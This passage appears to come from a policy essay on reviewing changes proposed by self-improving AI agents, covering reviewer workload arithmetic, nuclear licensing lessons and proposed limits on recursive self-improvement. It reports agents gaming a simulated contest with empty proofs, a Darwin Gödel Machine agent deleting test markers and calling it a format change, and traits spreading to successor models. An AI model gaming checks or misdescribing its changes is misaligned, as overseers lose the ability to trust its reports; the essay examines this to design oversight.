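The agent has a good argument that its chemistry answers need no review. In the spring, reviewers approved the current model as a source of answers to science and maths questions. The new answers are correct, and a reader would find nothing wrong with them.

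In June the developer briefly trained the model further on customer conversations, so the model that wrote the answers isn't quite the one the reviewers approved. The successor will also begin from the same starting model as the one that wrote the answers, which makes it easier for a trait to pass between them through data that looks harmless. The reviewers therefore spend their time testing the retrained model, including on subjects far from chemistry, and leave a script to check the answers. If the developer had not retrained the model, a self-assessment would have been enough.

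The developer could avoid this review by having the spring version of the model write the answers, but only if it has kept that version. This would remove the reason for the review, although designing around a threshold sounds suspicious after San Onofre.

The longer run is difficult for a different reason: it changes no data, code, weights or tests. The same agent would do the same work with the same permissions, but a person would check it less often. A rule that only listed the parts of an AI system would not cover this change.

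The longer run needs review because it removes a check that the agent's approval relied on. According to the baseline, the reviewers accepted some gaps in the agent's automated monitoring because a person would read its log every eight hours. If the eight-hour interval had been only a habit based on when the shift ended, and no approval had relied on it, the developer could have written a self-assessment instead.

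The agent could point out that its last 40 runs went well. That is some evidence, but those runs lasted eight hours each, and OpenAI's internal model for long tasks failed in ways its earlier tests had not captured. Groups of agents can also go wrong quickly. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), an analyst's essay, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, and people read the complaints only afterwards.

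A human check every eight hours would also have come too late there. The reviewers should therefore insist on an alarm that pauses the run automatically, which probably matters more than whether the run lasts 24 or 72 hours.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the developer's agents propose 1,000 changes a week, of which 10 need prior review. Screening and self-assessment together filter what reaches the reviewers. This filter catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. The reviewers therefore receive about 59 changes, of which only 15% need prior review, and they never see the one that the filter missed.

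If each review takes four hours, the developer needs about six full-time reviewers. These numbers are invented, but in general, when few changes need review, most of the reviewers' work comes from false alarms, even if the false-alarm rate is low.

With ten times as many changes in the same proportions, the filter flags about 585 each week and misses ten. The developer would need about 59 reviewers. If it keeps six, they can review 60 changes a week, and after four weeks 2,100 are waiting, which is 35 weeks of work. The reviewers would probably speed up under that pressure. To keep up with the flagged changes, they could spend only about 25 minutes on each one.

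When a batch grows from 1,000 changes to 10,000, the number of important changes may not grow in proportion. If the extra 9,000 are all trivial, the filter flags about 508 changes but still catches only nine that need review. Reviewers who find nothing in about 98 of every 100 flagged changes are likely to stop looking carefully.

Volumes like these are realistic. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Frontier. If each agent proposed one change a week, the same filter would lead to 1,755 reviews a week, enough work for about 175 people.

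The developer can also make the filter stricter, so that it flags more changes, or looser. For 1,000 changes, the results might be:

| Filter | Warranted reviews | Unnecessary reviews | Share warranted | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (wrongly flags 1%) | 7 | 10 | 41% | 3 |
| Original (wrongly flags 5%) | 9 | 50 | 15% | 1 |
| Stricter (wrongly flags 20%) | 9.9 | 198 | 5% | 0.1 |

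Switching from the looser filter to the original one adds about 21 reviews for each additional change caught that needs review. Switching from the original to the stricter one adds 166, or about four months of one reviewer's time. That could be worthwhile if a missed change would ruin a training run, but many changes that need review will turn out to be fine. If only one in ten is harmful, catching one more harmful change takes over three years of a reviewer's time.

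The best setting also depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose a reviewer who has four hours finds the problem in 90% of harmful changes. With 85 minutes the figure is 75%, with 25 minutes 40%, and with seven minutes 10%. For 10,000 changes a week and six reviewers, this gives:

| Filter | Reviews a week | Minutes per review | Harmful changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 169 | 85 | 53% |
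| Original | 585 | 25 | 36% |
| Stricter | 2,079 | 7 | 10% |

At the lower volume, the original filter and the same six people would have caught 81%. At the higher volume, the strictest filter does worst because nobody has time to read what it flags. The filters' ranking depends on how much accuracy reviewers lose when they hurry. If they could find 60% of problems in 25 minutes, the original filter would catch 54%, slightly more than the looser one. A developer can measure that loss by timing its reviewers on changes with known faults.

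Making the filter more accurate helps more than making it stricter or looser. A script can often detect from the list of edited files whether a change affects a reward or a test, so such criteria should cause few false alarms. If the filter still caught nine of the ten but wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, reviewers would receive 19 changes instead of 58 without missing any more of the ten.

### What too much review cost at nuclear plants

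Companies sometimes abandon good changes to avoid a review. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) recounts that, under the old nuclear rule, licensees withdrew some beneficial changes once they learned they needed a licence amendment. They also applied for amendments for many changes that had little or no effect on the plant. The institute represents the companies that wanted a looser rule, and it gives no count or examples. However, the NRC reached a similar view of the burden in 1999, and withdrawn changes are hard to count because nobody submits them.

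Units 3 and 4 at Vogtle, a nuclear plant in Georgia, were the first US reactors to go fully through a newer licensing process, in which the licence incorporates a standard design. The design documents sort information into tiers, and the licensee needed an amendment for any departure from the information in one tier, called Tier 2*. Some documents belonged entirely to this tier, so the licensee had to apply for an amendment even to edit a bibliography, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024).

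By August 2023 the NRC had finished reviewing 195 amendment requests for the two reactors. Average review time rose from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016. Managers then set a target of finishing 90% of reviews within 180 days. Timeliness improved, but over the whole project only 63% met that limit. More than half of the requests also needed a separate exemption from the standard design. In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC concedes that evaluating a request a second time as an exemption added no assurance of safety when the request concerned the plant's construction tests and their pass criteria. It also acknowledges that some changes that needed exemptions "may not have been important to safety".

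It is less clear how much harm this did. The NRC concluded that its work had not unnecessarily delayed construction, and it approved most requests by the date the licensee had asked for. *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned* (Nichol, 2022), a presentation for the Nuclear Energy Institute, lists 215 licensing actions among the project's regulatory delays. Each side has an interest in its own account. The NRC also needed a dedicated office and high priority for the work to achieve its good record on deadlines, and after 2017 no other US nuclear plants were under construction. The agency expects setting priorities to be harder when it has several projects at once, as an AI review team normally does.

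The NRC reduced the burden of review partly by sorting requests by complexity. For some simple requests, the project office wrote the safety evaluation and technical specialists checked it. Two such reviews took 46 and 63 days. For complex requests, the NRC assembled a team as soon as the licensee announced its plans and explained what it expected before the application arrived. An AI developer could likewise agree on the necessary tests before an agent spends a week on a change.

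The second remedy was to judge a change by its effect instead of by the document it appears in. The July proposal would let licensees apply criteria like those in 50.59 to Vogtle's Tier 2* information. AI developers could easily repeat the original mistake by requiring review for every edit to a folder of safety tests. The folder would probably also contain notes and spelling errors, and each correction would take a reviewer's time.

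### A habit that later models inherited

A missed change can also cause problems, particularly if it affects a successor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins through several of the company's models. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and the reward for this style happened to favour answers that mentioned these creatures, scoring them higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

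During training, goblins and gremlins became more common outside the Nerdy setting at nearly the same rate as within it. OpenAI attributes this to model-written answers containing the habit going back into the training data, which strengthened it. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It found the cause only months later, after GPT-5.5 had started training. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it.

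Reviewing the reward beforehand might not have prevented this, because no reviewer would have thought to count mentions of goblins. A good reviewer could still have asked whether a reward meant for one personality affected the others. The delay is more worrying than the habit, which was harmless and so obvious that employees kept reporting it. A tendency to leave failures out of reports could spread in the same way, and people would take much longer to notice it.

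In the staffing example, the original filter misses one change a week that needed review. If the developer trains a successor every eight weeks, eight missed changes go into each successor, or 80 at ten times the volume. Before the training run, the developer can fix a harmful edit by deleting it, but afterwards the developer may have to retrain the model. This is the best reason to accept some unnecessary reviews, especially of changes to rewards and data.

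### How strict the threshold should be

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from AI, wants countries to press AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until the research to make it safe has been done. Its policy director makes this call in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026) and attributes the demand to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. Türk had also asked countries to agree on international red lines for AI, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

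The best argument for a limit is about speed. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which more than 20 organisations signed, argues that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. The staffing figures support this. If reviewers are scarce and agents propose ten times as many changes, any threshold will either let more changes through or leave less time for each review, a choice that slowing the agents down avoids.

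Neither statement defines what companies would have to limit, which weakens this position. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether the limits would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. If they did, the faster kernel in the constructed example might have to wait for years of safety research.

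Others would allow self-improvement if somebody outside the company approves it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes a bill planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California. Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models and place independent auditors inside every frontier lab. AI Safety Connect's signatories also want an independent authority, and a common threshold that outsiders verify.

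The main concern is that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", as AI Safety Connect puts it. San Onofre is good evidence for this concern, but it is also a warning about relying on outside review, because inspectors checked the assessment there and found nothing wrong. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), from a workshop with 20 experts, cites an earlier call by scientists for a red line against AI improving itself without human approval, but acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

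An agency would also run out of reviewers if it set the threshold for review too low. Khanna's agency would focus on four developers. If each proposed 1,000 changes a week and used the original filter, the agency would have to do about 12,000 reviews a year. By comparison, the NRC handled 195 amendment requests for Vogtle in over a decade. If the agency reviewed only the training plans for successors, and each developer trained six a year, it would have 24 reviews a year. It could then examine each plan thoroughly and leave rewards and tests to an independent body inside each company, whose decisions it would audit.

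Finding reviewers would still be difficult. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems, and he distrusts private testers paid by the companies they test. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that gave top ratings to their risky mortgage securities. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

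Opponents of strict review worry that it slows useful work, including work that makes systems safer. The nuclear industry has made this case most fully, and its best evidence is that licensees withdrew beneficial changes. Some opposition in AI goes further. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), an essay critical of the Trump administration, reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

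Lorica is a more moderate sceptic. He is cautious about new regulation and worries that a coordinated slowdown would affect competition. He also doubts proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a company may use a model for its own research, because public use may not reveal how the model would behave with access to the company's research tools. But he thinks short delays for safety testing are reasonable, and that it would be more practical to require companies to evaluate a model before it helps build a successor. He isn't sure that a company's own assessment would be enough.

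Suppose a developer discovers that its monitor overlooks one type of network connection. Repairing the monitor changes a safeguard that earlier approvals relied on, so the repair needs prior review. If the review queue is two weeks long, the agents could run that long with a known gap. The developer can move the repair to the front of the queue and pause the agents it affects. The agents then lose a day or two of work, which gives the developer a reason to keep the review short. Exempting every change described as protective would be a mistake, because descriptions can be inaccurate. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, agent 114 described its removal of the test markers as a change of format.
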